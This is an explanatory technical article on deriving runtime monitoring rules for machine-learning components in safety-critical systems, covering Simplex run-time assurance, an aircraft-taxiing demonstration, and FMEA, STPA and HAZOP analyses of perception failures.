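# Deriving runtime monitoring rules for machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

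## Runtime monitors and the learned components they watch

A runtime monitor observes part of a working machine and raises an alarm or intervenes when a check fails. A learned component, today usually a neural network, is a part whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of programming line by line. Monitoring learned components matters most in safety-critical systems. The US National Academies' consensus study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines these as engineered systems whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, anti-lock brakes, ventilators and chemical plants.

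To taxi along a runway without a pilot steering, an aircraft can use a wing-mounted camera that films the ground ahead and a neural network that estimates from each image how far the aircraft has strayed sideways from the painted centreline. A controller then steers to bring this distance, called the cross-track error, back to zero. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) describes such a network. It takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, has on the order of 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters, and outputs a single number, the estimated cross-track error.

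Suppose every training image was taken in the morning. In the afternoon the shadows fall the other way, and the network places the centreline several metres from its true position. That wrong estimate is a failure mode, a way in which a component can fail to do what it should. The hazard is the aircraft rolling towards the edge of the runway, which is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm under some conditions of its surroundings. The failure mode and the hazard can each occur without the other. A bad estimate that lasts a tenth of a second barely moves the aircraft, and an aircraft can slide towards the edge on ice while the network's estimates are perfect.

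The same distinction between failure mode and hazard applies to the 2018 accident in which an autonomous Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies, the perception system kept switching its label for the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, which delayed the braking. The failure mode was the unstable label, and the hazard was a car approaching a person without slowing down.

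A monitor can guard against the runway hazard without access to the network. A small conventional program can get the aircraft's position from GPS, compare it with a map of the runway, and brake when the aircraft gets too close to the edge. The braking is the intervention, and whatever takes control from the network is the fallback.

### Why engineers do not simply certify the network

Showing that the network is correct would be simpler than monitoring it, and engineers do roughly that for conventional software. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) of the avionics company Collins Aerospace summarized DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, as a demand that software implement its requirements "and nothing else". Engineers have three main ways of showing that software meets this demand, and all three are difficult to apply to a trained network.

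Every piece of code should be traceable to a requirement that explains why it is there. But a neural network's code is generic arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on millions of weights set during training, no single one of which represents a design decision. The closest thing to a specification is the training data, which the National Academies point out is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

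Another is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. In ordinary software, an unexercised branch suggests that a test is missing or that the code does something nobody asked for. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, notes that full coverage of a neural network is too easy to reach and detects neither unintended behaviour nor gaps in the data. Researchers have tried measuring coverage of neurons instead of lines of code. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, object that a neuron, unlike a program variable, has no clear meaning, so a high coverage score may be unrelated to the property under test.

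The remaining option is mathematical proof, which is hard to apply to perception models partly because of their size. The National Academies judged that verification methods, which researchers benchmark on small image sets, were orders of magnitude behind the perception models in use. Nobody knows, either, how to specify in terms of pixels that an image contains a car, so it is unclear what to prove. Proof works better on small networks. Cofer reports an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network with the verification tool Marabou. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction at less than 2,750 metres. It also found a case, of the kind certification is supposed to rule out, in which the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

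The National Academies contrast the best image classifier they cite, which is right 97.0 percent of the time on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, with a common requirement for safety-critical systems of one error in a billion. The comparison is loose, since one misread image rarely causes an accident, but the two error rates differ by a factor of about thirty million, so the gap is large even allowing for that. They conclude that the system has to reach the target even though the learned component can't, and a monitor that bounds the component from outside is one way to do that.

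### The monitor, the switch and the fallback

The standard arrangement is called the Simplex architecture, and it belongs to a wider family called run-time assurance. A primary controller does the job and can be arbitrarily complex. A backup controller does something simple and reliable, such as braking. A monitor between the controllers and the machine switches control from one to the other.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a compact definition of the switch. Write $x$ for the current state of the machine (position, speed, heading), $u_{des}$ for the command that the primary controller proposes and $u_b$ for the backup's command. The monitor predicts where the machine will be one time step from now if it obeys $u_{des}$. The command that actually reaches the machine is then

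$$u_{act} = \begin{cases} u_{des} & \text{if the predicted state lies in the safe set } C_S \\ u_b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the safe set, which is central to runtime monitoring, from the larger permitted set of states that break no rule at this instant. A state belongs to the safe set only if the controller can keep the machine inside that set from then on. In the paper's example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is still in the permitted set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because braking can no longer prevent a crash.

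This is why the monitor only needs to look one step ahead. Suppose the machine is in the safe set. If the proposed command would keep it there, the monitor can allow the command, because the backup will still work from the next state. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, which works because the current state is safe. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the machine never leaves the safe set.

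The design is attractive because the argument holds for any primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. They also warn that run-time assurance does not excuse having no confidence in the primary controller. The argument depends on an accurate model of how the machine moves and an accurate reading of its current state. When the learned component provides that reading, as in taxiing, the monitor needs another source for it.

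The industry standard for this design is ASTM F3269, first issued in 2017 for unmanned aircraft containing "complex functions". *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the 2021 edition and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance. The complex function can be a neural network or a human. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. This is impressive evidence for the architecture but weaker evidence for monitoring neural networks, since that system contains no machine learning and had trustworthy measurements.

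### The taxiing demonstration of 2020

Collins Aerospace tried the architecture on a network in a project for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, and says the test bed was Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. Cofer presented the results in September 2020.

The team set two goals, to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and to avoid stopping it unnecessarily. The second goal concerns permissiveness, the degree to which a monitor leaves the system free to operate. Without it, a monitor could trivially meet the first goal by keeping the aircraft parked.

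Cofer describes three monitors that estimate the cross-track error by conventional means:

- A GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
- A computer-vision monitor finds the centreline with classical edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS position.
- An inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate, and serves when neither of the others is available.

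A selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence and passes it to a contingency manager, which issues a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command. SLOW shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover and the monitors time to reach a more certain result, so uncertainty less often leads to a full stop on the runway. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the code matches them.

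The team deliberately trained the network badly to provoke failures. They trained one version only on morning images and tested it taxiing at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. The monitor intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe.

The demonstration shows that the design can catch a network with one kind of defect, but not how reliably. Cofer's slides give no number of runs, no rate of unnecessary stops, and no trial in which the monitors themselves were at fault. Taxiing is also a favourable case, because the runway is on a map and GPS provides a check that doesn't depend on the network. Cofer asks whether engineers can always define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They could for taxiing, but it is much less obvious that they could for recognising a pedestrian.

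Other groups took different approaches to the same problem. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, by Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), used the X-Plane flight simulator to search for failures in Boeing's experimental taxiing network. Retraining the network using those findings removed several of the failures, but not all. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann at NASA, studied a camera-based network for the same task.

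The Collins team moved on to airborne collision avoidance and published a flight test in September 2022. In the set-up Cofer showed in May 2023, a neural planner and a conventional backup planner each propose a route around an intruding aircraft. The monitor predicts both aircraft's paths, assesses whether they stay well clear of each other, and selects a plan. The trials again included a deliberately defective network. Drones have since become a common test bed. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests in which the safety functions ran independently of an unassured autopilot, and *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes drone tests of neural controllers meant for inspecting spacecraft.

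### From a hazard to a rule

The architecture does not specify what the monitor should check, so engineers have to work that out by hand. They start with a hazard and identify an observable condition, then set a margin, choose an intervention, write a formal rule and test it. Taxiing can illustrate all of these steps.

The hazard comes from a structured analysis (failure mode and effects analysis, HAZOP and STPA are the usual methods). Here it is the aircraft running off the side of the runway. A monitor cannot observe "about to run off", so engineers need a condition made of things it can measure, such as the estimated cross-track error $c$. Then comes the margin. The estimate may be off by some amount $e$, and the aircraft will drift a further distance $d$ before it stops. If the runway extends $w$ metres to each side of the centreline, a simple version of the rule is that at all times

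$$|c| + e + d < w$$

In a hypothetical case where $w$ is 15 metres, an aircraft 9 metres off the centreline, with 2 metres of uncertainty and 3 metres of drift, scores 14 and may continue. If GPS drops out and the uncertainty grows to 5 metres, the score rises to 17 and the monitor has to act, even though the aircraft has not moved. The intervention can be to slow down or to halt. Slowing down reduces the drift $d$, and a fresh sighting of the centreline reduces the uncertainty $e$, so the aircraft may be able to resume without a full stop. Writing "at all times" in a language with exact semantics, such as signal temporal logic, turns the sentence into a rule that a machine can check. Engineers can then introduce faults, such as the morning-only network, to test whether the rule fires in time.

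*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) provides a useful checklist for the resulting rules. Each monitored condition should be listed with the assumption behind it, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the authority responsible for resolving the event. The deadline is easy to forget, but an alarm is useless if it arrives too late to brake.

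### Written rules and fitted monitors

A person wrote the runway rule, and others can read and challenge it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, consider this kind of monitor well established wherever engineers can measure the relevant states and formalise the hazards. Camera-based perception often does not meet these conditions. There may be no simpler instrument to check its output, and safety engineers cannot interpret a rule about the activation of a neuron in the network.

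The alternative is to fit the monitor to data as well, so that it learns which statistical patterns in the network's inputs, internal activity or outputs accompany failure. Dario and colleagues separate two targets that are often confused. Out-of-distribution inputs are unlike the training data, while out-of-model-scope inputs are those that a particular model gets wrong, whether or not they resemble the training data. A network can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones, so detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a rough way to detect errors. *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning monitors that take context into account.

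Fitted monitors have the same weakness they are supposed to guard against. The National Academies explain that a network learns only the features its training task required, so a novelty detector can miss a new kind of object that differs in some other respect. Nobody can test before deployment whether the training data varied in all the ways that matter. The Collins team used both kinds of monitor but relied on the conventional estimates to decide whether the aircraft was near the edge. A fourth monitor compared the camera images with the network's training data to help the aircraft recover from a temporary SLOW or HALT.

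### Stopping one aircraft, tracking a fleet

"Monitoring" can also mean tracking performance over longer periods, as when a hospital checks the accuracy of its pneumonia detector from month to month or a manufacturer compares error rates across thousands of cars. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) reviews the literature on this kind of monitoring. It can reveal that a model trained on one hospital's scanners does badly on another's, but it cannot prevent a failure in the next two seconds. A runtime monitor of the Simplex type can, but *CUBICS* (2026) criticizes such monitors for typically reporting only whether a constraint holds, without estimating the probability of failure.

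Slow tracking can use the fast monitor's logs. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, frequent activation of a safety filter can indicate that margins are shrinking, even when no single event counts as a failure.

The National Academies describe a mature process for conventional systems, from hazard analysis to certification, and expect safety to depend more on runtime monitoring once systems include learned components. In many settings, a person still does the monitoring. Surgical robots typically rely on expert supervision. The National Academies cite factory studies in which human monitoring broke down as tasks grew more complex and each person had more robots to watch. The National Academies also found little in the academic literature, standards or engineering practice on evaluating learned components in operation.

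## Listing the ways a learned component can fail

A written rule can only catch a failure that somebody thought of in advance, so engineers start by listing possible failures. The oldest of the usual methods is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces it to a 1949 US military standard and says Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

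An FMEA works from the bottom up. A team divides the system into components and writes down what each one is for. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), an FMEA of vehicle cameras, describes the rest of the work in four stages: identifying the failure modes, confirming the causes and effects of each, ranking them by risk, and acting on the riskiest.

Whether an event counts as a cause, a failure mode or an effect depends on the level of the analysis. Suppose low sun washes out part of an image, a network misses a pedestrian, and the car fails to slow down. The miss is an effect for someone analysing the camera, a failure mode for someone analysing the network, and a cause for someone analysing the braking. A team has to pick one level and use it throughout. The component's output is the natural choice for a monitor, because that is usually the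 data available to it.

### A table for a pedestrian detector

Take a hypothetical detector that receives camera images and passes on a box, a label and a confidence score for each pedestrian. A failure is a departure from the component's function, so the team has to write the function down first. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives a usable version for pedestrian recognition. Within any sequence of N images, the detector must correctly find each pedestrian in the critical range, often enough and with small enough position errors to avoid a collision. The team has to supply N, the range and the permitted errors. It can then list the departures:

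| Failure mode | Effect on the car | Possible cause | Possible means of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: no box for a pedestrian in range | Does not slow down | Few similar people in the training data | Radar or lidar reports an object where the detector reports none |
| Late: the first box appears when the pedestrian is already close | Brakes too late | Pedestrian half hidden; slow processing | Time stamps; distance at first detection |
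| Phantom: a box with nobody there | Emergency stop for nothing | Reflection or poster; a misleading pattern learned in training | Other sensors find nothing; the object moves implausibly |
| Misplaced: the box is in the wrong position | Passes too close, or brakes for the wrong spot | Camera knocked out of alignment; sloping road | Compare the distance with lidar |
| Flickering: the box comes and goes | Hesitates, or brakes late | Confidence hovering around the cut-off | Count the gaps in each object's track |
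| Confidently mislabelled: a pedestrian labelled as a signpost | Expects the object to stay where it is | Poorly calibrated confidence; unusual clothing | Movement that does not fit the label |

Each entry in the effects column holds only for certain distances and speeds. *The missing link* (2021) notes that missing a vehicle close to the car may be hazardous, while the same miss far away may be benign. It therefore defines patterns of error, such as all misses within 20 metres, and includes only the hazardous ones in the safety argument. A row that lists only "missed pedestrian" covers both cases and is too vague to act on.

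How long an error lasts also matters. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker, software that links detections from one image to the next, can bridge gaps of two or three images. After nine consecutive misses it drops the object, and five more misses, fourteen in total, lead to a crash. The Uber car in Tempe had a related problem, since its detections persisted but their labels kept changing.

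Phantoms are harder to judge. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) describes how a false alarm can trigger an emergency stop, while a miss can keep the car from decelerating properly. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) treats phantoms as a comfort issue, not a safety-critical one. That seems too lenient when a car brakes hard with a lorry close behind it. The same paper notes that a large position error can count as both a phantom and a miss, so a monitor may report one misplaced pedestrian as two faults.

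Phantoms are also easier for a monitor to detect than misses, because a phantom gives the monitor something to check. Burton suggests that designers may therefore prefer a model with fewer misses, even if it produces some sporadic phantoms that later processing can filter out.

The last row is the most awkward because Burton's own FMEA-style table has two rows for incorrect classification, both with "N/A" in the column for measures during operation. One of them concerns unreliable confidence scores. When a detector is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the detections it scores at 0.8 are correct. With bad calibration, a confidence threshold will let through the errors it was supposed to stop. The remedy Burton lists, temperature scaling, rescales the scores before deployment.

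*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) distinguishes fault detection (establishing that something is wrong) from fault identification (establishing which failure mode is active). Identification matters here because different failure modes call for different responses. For example, a vehicle should brake if its perception system has missed a pedestrian, but not if it has detected a pedestrian who isn't there.

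### Deciding which failures come first

A real FMEA can run to hundreds of rows, so teams need a way to rank them. The traditional one is the risk priority number:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

$S$ is the severity of the effect, $O$ is how often the cause occurs, and $D$ is how hard the failure is to detect. Each is scored from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, so a detection score of 10 means that existing checks will almost certainly miss the failure. Their product ranges from 1 to 1,000.

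Suppose the team gives the missed pedestrian a severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and a detection score of 5. It gives the phantom 4, 5 and 5. Both products are 100:

$$10 \times 2 \times 5 = 4 \times 5 \times 5 = 100$$

The first failure can kill someone and the second is mostly a nuisance, yet they get the same score, because multiplying the ratings lets a higher occurrence offset a lower severity.

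In 2019, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American car industry body, and its German counterpart VDA merged their separate manuals into one handbook. It introduced a seven-step procedure and replaced the RPN with a rating called action priority (AIAG, 2019). Teams look up the three scores in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, and get a rating of high, medium or low. A high rating requires an improvement or a strong written justification for leaving things as they are. A medium rating should have one or the other, and a low rating requires nothing.

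Barsalou illustrates the difference with two failures that both have an RPN of 120. Severity, occurrence and detection scores of 10, 6 and 2 give a high priority, while scores of 2, 6 and 10 give a low one. By the same logic, the missed pedestrian should have a higher priority than the phantom.

This weakness was known before 2019. AIAG's *FMEA 4* (2008) suggested that the RPN should not be the primary means of assessing risk, and Quality Digest (2020) notes that the older approach required attention to any severity of 9 or 10, regardless of the RPN. The new rating, action priority, does not necessarily reduce the work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores and compared action priority with a rule of acting on every RPN of 100 or more. The number of required actions did not change if teams acted on both high and medium priorities, and fell only if they acted on high priorities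 alone.

The handbook's chapter on monitoring and system response is a more useful addition for monitor designers. The ordinary detection score covers checks made before the customer gets the product, such as inspection and sampling. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), a standard that draws on the handbook, has a supplementary analysis that scores frequency and monitoring. These scores are closer to what matters for a runtime monitor, which is how often a fault arises in use and how well the vehicle detects it.

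### Why occurrence is hard to score

Action priority still depends heavily on the occurrence score. In one of Barsalou's examples, a failure with a severity of 8 and an occurrence of 1 gets a low priority whatever its detection score, so somebody has to justify scoring the occurrence as 1.

Engineers can look at test rigs, warranty returns and field data for a brake hose or a relay. These parts wear out at fairly stable rates from one car to the next. A trained network does not wear out. It normally makes the same mistake on the same image on its first day and its thousandth, so its failure rate depends on how often such images turn up.

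Burton puts this formally. Write $P(i)$ for the probability that input $i$ turns up in operation. Let $A(i)$ mean that the input meets the assumptions of the design, such as daylight and a clean lens, and let $G(i)$ mean that the component's output is good enough. The component is acceptable if

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\wedge G(i)} P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} P(i)} \ge AC$$

where $AC$ is the lowest tolerable probability of success. The left-hand side is the share of in-scope inputs that the component handles properly, weighted by how common they are. The trouble is $P$, which Burton says nobody can characterise perfectly for something as complex as driving. Engineers instead count failures in a set of test inputs and divide by the size of the set, which treats every test input as equally likely.

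Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians in daylight and 20 percent at dusk. If 5 percent of encounters happen at dusk, it misses about 2 percent overall. If 30 percent do, as on a winter commuter route, the same network misses nearly 7 percent.

The misses also come in clusters, because consecutive images are almost the same and a network that misses a pedestrian in one will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. If the detector missed a pedestrian in each image independently with a probability of 1 percent, nine misses in a row would have a probability of $10^{-18}$, and the tracker would practically never drop anyone. Burton warns that consecutive errors may be harder to detect than sporadic ones, which filters can remove.

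*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that accurately estimating the failure rate of a reliable component takes a lot of data, and that engineers need to quantify the uncertainty in their estimates. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is at most one in a million takes about three million independent trials with no failures. Retraining the network puts much of that evidence in doubt.

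A team can still use the column if it writes a separate score for each condition, with a range, and avoids low scores that it cannot support. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* recommends treating a model as an unreliable component that may err for unknown reasons at unknown times. On that view, a severe failure needs a safeguard even if nobody has seen it yet.

### Analysing the development process

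The pedestrian table starts from a detector that is already trained. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) covers the development process instead. The team, mainly from the self-driving company Torc Robotics, adapts the process FMEA that manufacturers use for production lines. Their version divides machine-learning development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the deployed model.

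Each step has failure modes, causes and known good practices. In preprocessing, for example, the guide word "missing" points to poor handling of missing values. This can bias the model, and the listed remedy is a standard cleaning procedure. The guide word "incorrect" points to wrong scaling of the data. The template keeps the ratings for severity, occurrence and detection, along with the traditional risk priority number (RPN).

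Schmitt and colleagues recommend that data requests specify conditions such as season and time of day. A reviewer using their template would therefore have had a reason to ask about afternoon images for the taxiing network that Collins Aerospace trained only on morning ones. But the template would not have stopped the aircraft once that network was steering. It provides causes for the component table and ways of removing them, and only a few of its entries, such as performance indicators with an established range, concern the system in operation.

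ML FMEA is also untested. Schmitt and colleagues write that a proof of concept showing the benefits of applying it is still to come.

### Hazards without a failed component

A component can also contribute to a hazard while doing exactly what its designers wanted. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) sort a learned component's dangerous outputs into four hazard contribution modes. The mode depends on whether the output is expected, given what developers required and saw in validation, and whether it is accurate.

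A learned component can fail even when its behaviour is accurate. In one example, a lane-keeping network correctly measures its distance to a lane marking, but the marking is old and roadworks have since moved the lane. This behaviour is expected and accurate, yet the car drifts into the neighbouring lane. In another, a drone has learned to avoid collisions by banking left, which is a good manoeuvre in many situations. It banks left when it meets an aircraft head-on, although the rules of the air require both to bank right. Smith and colleagues class this as unexpected and accurate.

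An FMEA can overlook both cases because the component met its own standard. Smith and colleagues propose using their modes alongside FMEA. They think prevention during development will handle many of the expected modes, while the unexpected ones will rely more on runtime detection and recovery.

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, developed by Nancy Leveson, approaches such cases from the top. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. It then draws the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. For each command it looks for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types, and for the braking command they could look like this:

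| Type | Unsafe braking command | How it could arise with every part working as designed |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The car does not brake for a pedestrian ahead | The planner ignores objects outside the lane, and the pedestrian steps in from the kerb |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The car brakes hard with a lorry close behind | The planner has no information about traffic to the rear |
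| Too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts when the car can no longer stop in time | Detector, tracker and planner each wait a few images for confirmation |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The car releases the brake with the pedestrian just in front of the bumper | The pedestrian has dropped out of the camera's view |

The third row shows the kind of failure that an FMEA of the detector misses. Each delay would pass a component review on its own, but together they use up the stopping distance. Sulaman and colleagues, in a comparison discussed below, describe the restriction to a single cause per effect as a general limitation of FMEA.

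After finding the unsafe commands, the team works out why each could occur and turns the findings into constraints. One constraint for the last row would be "The car must not release the brake until another sensor confirms that the space ahead is clear."

STPA is harder to apply when the controller is a neural network, because there may be no separate commands with separate logic to examine. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. They divide a mission into phases, run the trained network through each phase, and add disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and delays. They use the failures they observe in place of an understanding of how the controller chooses its actions.

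Their test case is a simulated delivery drone in a forest. They trained the drone for 20 million time steps. They divided its mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and report on obstacle avoidance. With a single tree, the drone succeeded in 100 percent of flights in still air, 95 percent at a wind speed of 4.5 metres per second, 55 percent at 9 and 40 percent at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90 percent. The team attributes most of the failures to the fourth type of unsafe control action, because the drone steered away too weakly or, in wind, sometimes too strongly.

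The data from Senczyszyn and colleagues do not support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second around obstacles like those in training. They evaluated 20 flights per scenario, so a 95 percent success rate means one failure, and a drone with a true success rate of 80 percent would do at least that well about 7 percent of the time. More seriously, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres even in still air, where every flight counted as a success. The team had listed that violation as a hazard. The team also changed the training in response to its findings but does not report whether this helped.

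The results are more convincing for finding a monitor's limits. A sharp drop somewhere between 4.5 and 9 metres per second is a good reason to check the wind before letting the network fly, and a test in calm conditions would not have revealed it.

### Guide words

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. A team of experts represents the system as nodes with flows between them, then combines an attribute of a node, such as temperature, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "part of" and "other than". Each combination suggests a deviation from the design, and the team looks for its causes, consequences and remedies.

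The words are an effective memory aid. For example, "reverse" can be applied to the velocity that the pedestrian detector's tracker passes to the planner. A pedestrian is then stepping into the road while the velocity shows them walking away from it. The box, the label and the timing are all correct, and none of the six rows in the table above covers this failure. "Part of" suggests a case where only a child's head is visible above a parked car, so the box is too small and the distance estimate is wrong.

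Qi and colleagues tried this on an underwater robot that uses a neural network to find its dock. They analysed the system as a whole, how the network was developed, and how it works internally. At system level, combining "no" with "action" describes a robot that does nothing while the current pushes it off course. One cause is a loss of camera data. They suggest remedies including an acoustic guidance system, keeping the maximum safe distance when uncertain, and a check for blank images, which is already close to a monitor rule.

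Some of the words needed new definitions for the development level. "Less", for example, used to mean too little of an additive and now means too little data. Mistakes at this level, such as wrong labels, are called "latent hazards" because they cannot cause an accident directly. This part of the analysis largely overlaps with the ML FMEA, and the monitor has to work with what reaches the system level.

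### Robot-assisted mammography

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) combines guide words with STPA to analyse MammoBot, a two-armed research prototype. The robot holds patients with reduced upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray, which staff cannot do because of the radiation. It estimates the patient's posture from thermal cameras and measures contact forces at its wrists.

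The team first drew an eight-stage diagram of the whole procedure, with input from radiographers, roboticists and people with limited mobility. It then applied SHARD, a HAZOP-like method for computer systems that uses five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. For each deviation, the team recorded causes, effects, existing protection, a recommendation and a hazard level. Finally, it used STPA to look at unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient.

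SHARD mostly identified wrong values and bad timing, such as an arm moving before the system has validated the patient's posture. STPA identified understandable human behaviour at the wrong moment, which can cause harm even when nothing in the robot is broken. For example, a radiographer may accept a posture before it has stabilised, or a patient may move before the robot has returned to its rest position.

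The team refined all 19 of its original requirements and added eight. One originally required the robot to maintain posture during X-rays and report deviations. The refined version allows the exposure only when the posture is stable, the arms are still and the patient is ready, all at the same time. The team traced 13 of the 27 requirements to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both.

The small overlap between the two methods' findings is partly a product of the study's design, so it is weaker evidence for using both than it appears. The team ran SHARD first and deliberately left technical faults out of the STPA, so we cannot know from this study how many of them STPA would have found. The analysis also used a model of the procedure, not a robot in clinical use. Some requirements are still unfinished as rules, such as those that call for a "minimum stabilisation period" after a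 change of posture without giving its length.

### Comparing the methods on one system

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a forward collision avoidance system that detects obstacles by radar and camera, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not respond. They found that the methods gave similar results.

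This is a useful but not decisive check on the claim that STPA finds what FMEA cannot. The FMEA team compared its results with an STPA that Sulaman had led earlier, so the similarity may partly come from shared knowledge of the system. The comparison was qualitative, and the authors assumed a simple version of the object detection, which is the part where a learned component would cause the most trouble. The scoring is also odd, because a 5 for detectability on the printed scale means that controls will very probably catch the cause, so well-controlled failures would move up the list.

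Sun, Li and Zio (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, compared the four methods for an automatic emergency braking system. FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, is another recent technique. They used a theory of technology acceptance to judge how applicable and usable people find each method. This helps a company choose a method its engineers will accept, but it doesn't measure how many real hazards each method uncovers.

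The case for combining methods therefore rests more on how they work than on measured results. FMEA gives a detailed list of what one component can do wrong, HAZOP makes it harder to overlook a deviation, and STPA covers timing, context and people. A small team could reasonably start with STPA to find the dangerous commands, then use FMEA and HAZOP guide words to find how the learned component might cause them.

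### What the finished table must contain

Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) surveyed the literature in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* and found little work that systematically derives requirements for learned components and keeps them traceable to the requirements of the whole system. Most of the tables above don't do this either. For example, "Missed pedestrian, compare with radar" is a sensible entry, but it isn't specific enough to program.

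Burton gives an idea of what is missing. A requirement to detect a pedestrian in the road has to specify what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden, and how many consecutive errors the system can tolerate before it does something unsafe. For a monitor, each row needs at least:

- the deviation in measurable terms, with its range and duration
- the hazard and the unsafe command it leads to, and the context in which it does so
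- the time left between the first sign of the deviation and the hazard
- a signal that can reveal the deviation and does not fail for the same reason
- the response, and the harm that the response could do if the alarm is false

The missed-detection row could read as follows, using the earlier tracker figures and assuming ten images a second. The camera reports nothing for nine consecutive images while radar reports an object in the car's path. The tracker has dropped the object, the planner will not brake, and a collision becomes unavoidable after five more images, or half a second. The response is to brake, which is dangerous if the radar is wrong and another vehicle is close behind. An engineer can derive a braking rule from this row and see that waiting for the ninth miss leaves very little time.

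Some rows in the table will never yield a monitoring rule. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* suggests adding a generic "unknown failure mode", but such a row has no signal to check. The row for a pedestrian mislabelled with high confidence may not have one either. These rows should stay in the table, with the missing signal marked, to show which failures need protection other than monitoring. For these, Burton proposes stricter requirements on design and training, or limits on the conditions in which the system may operate.

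## Turning a hazard into a condition the monitor can observe

Like the runway hazard, the requirement that the car keep a safe distance must be turned into a test on signals that the monitor receives. If engineers choose the wrong signal, the monitor can miss the failure it should detect.

### From losses to signals in an emergency-braking system

*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) works through this step for automatic emergency braking. The simulated car combines radar and camera data to estimate its distance and relative speed to the "most important object", which could be the car ahead or a pedestrian stepping out. As the gap shrinks, the braking controller warns the driver, applies two stages of partial braking, and then brakes fully. It also sends a status number to the speed controller, which should release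 the throttle whenever that number isn't zero.

The team used STPA to get from a loss to a rule. One of their chains runs roughly as follows:

1. Loss: a collision injures or kills someone.
2. Hazard: the distance to the most important object is unsafe.
3. System constraint: the car must always keep a safe distance from that object.
4. Unsafe control action: the braking controller brakes without updating its status number.
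5. Causal factor: the controller's algorithm is faulty, so the speed controller keeps the throttle on.
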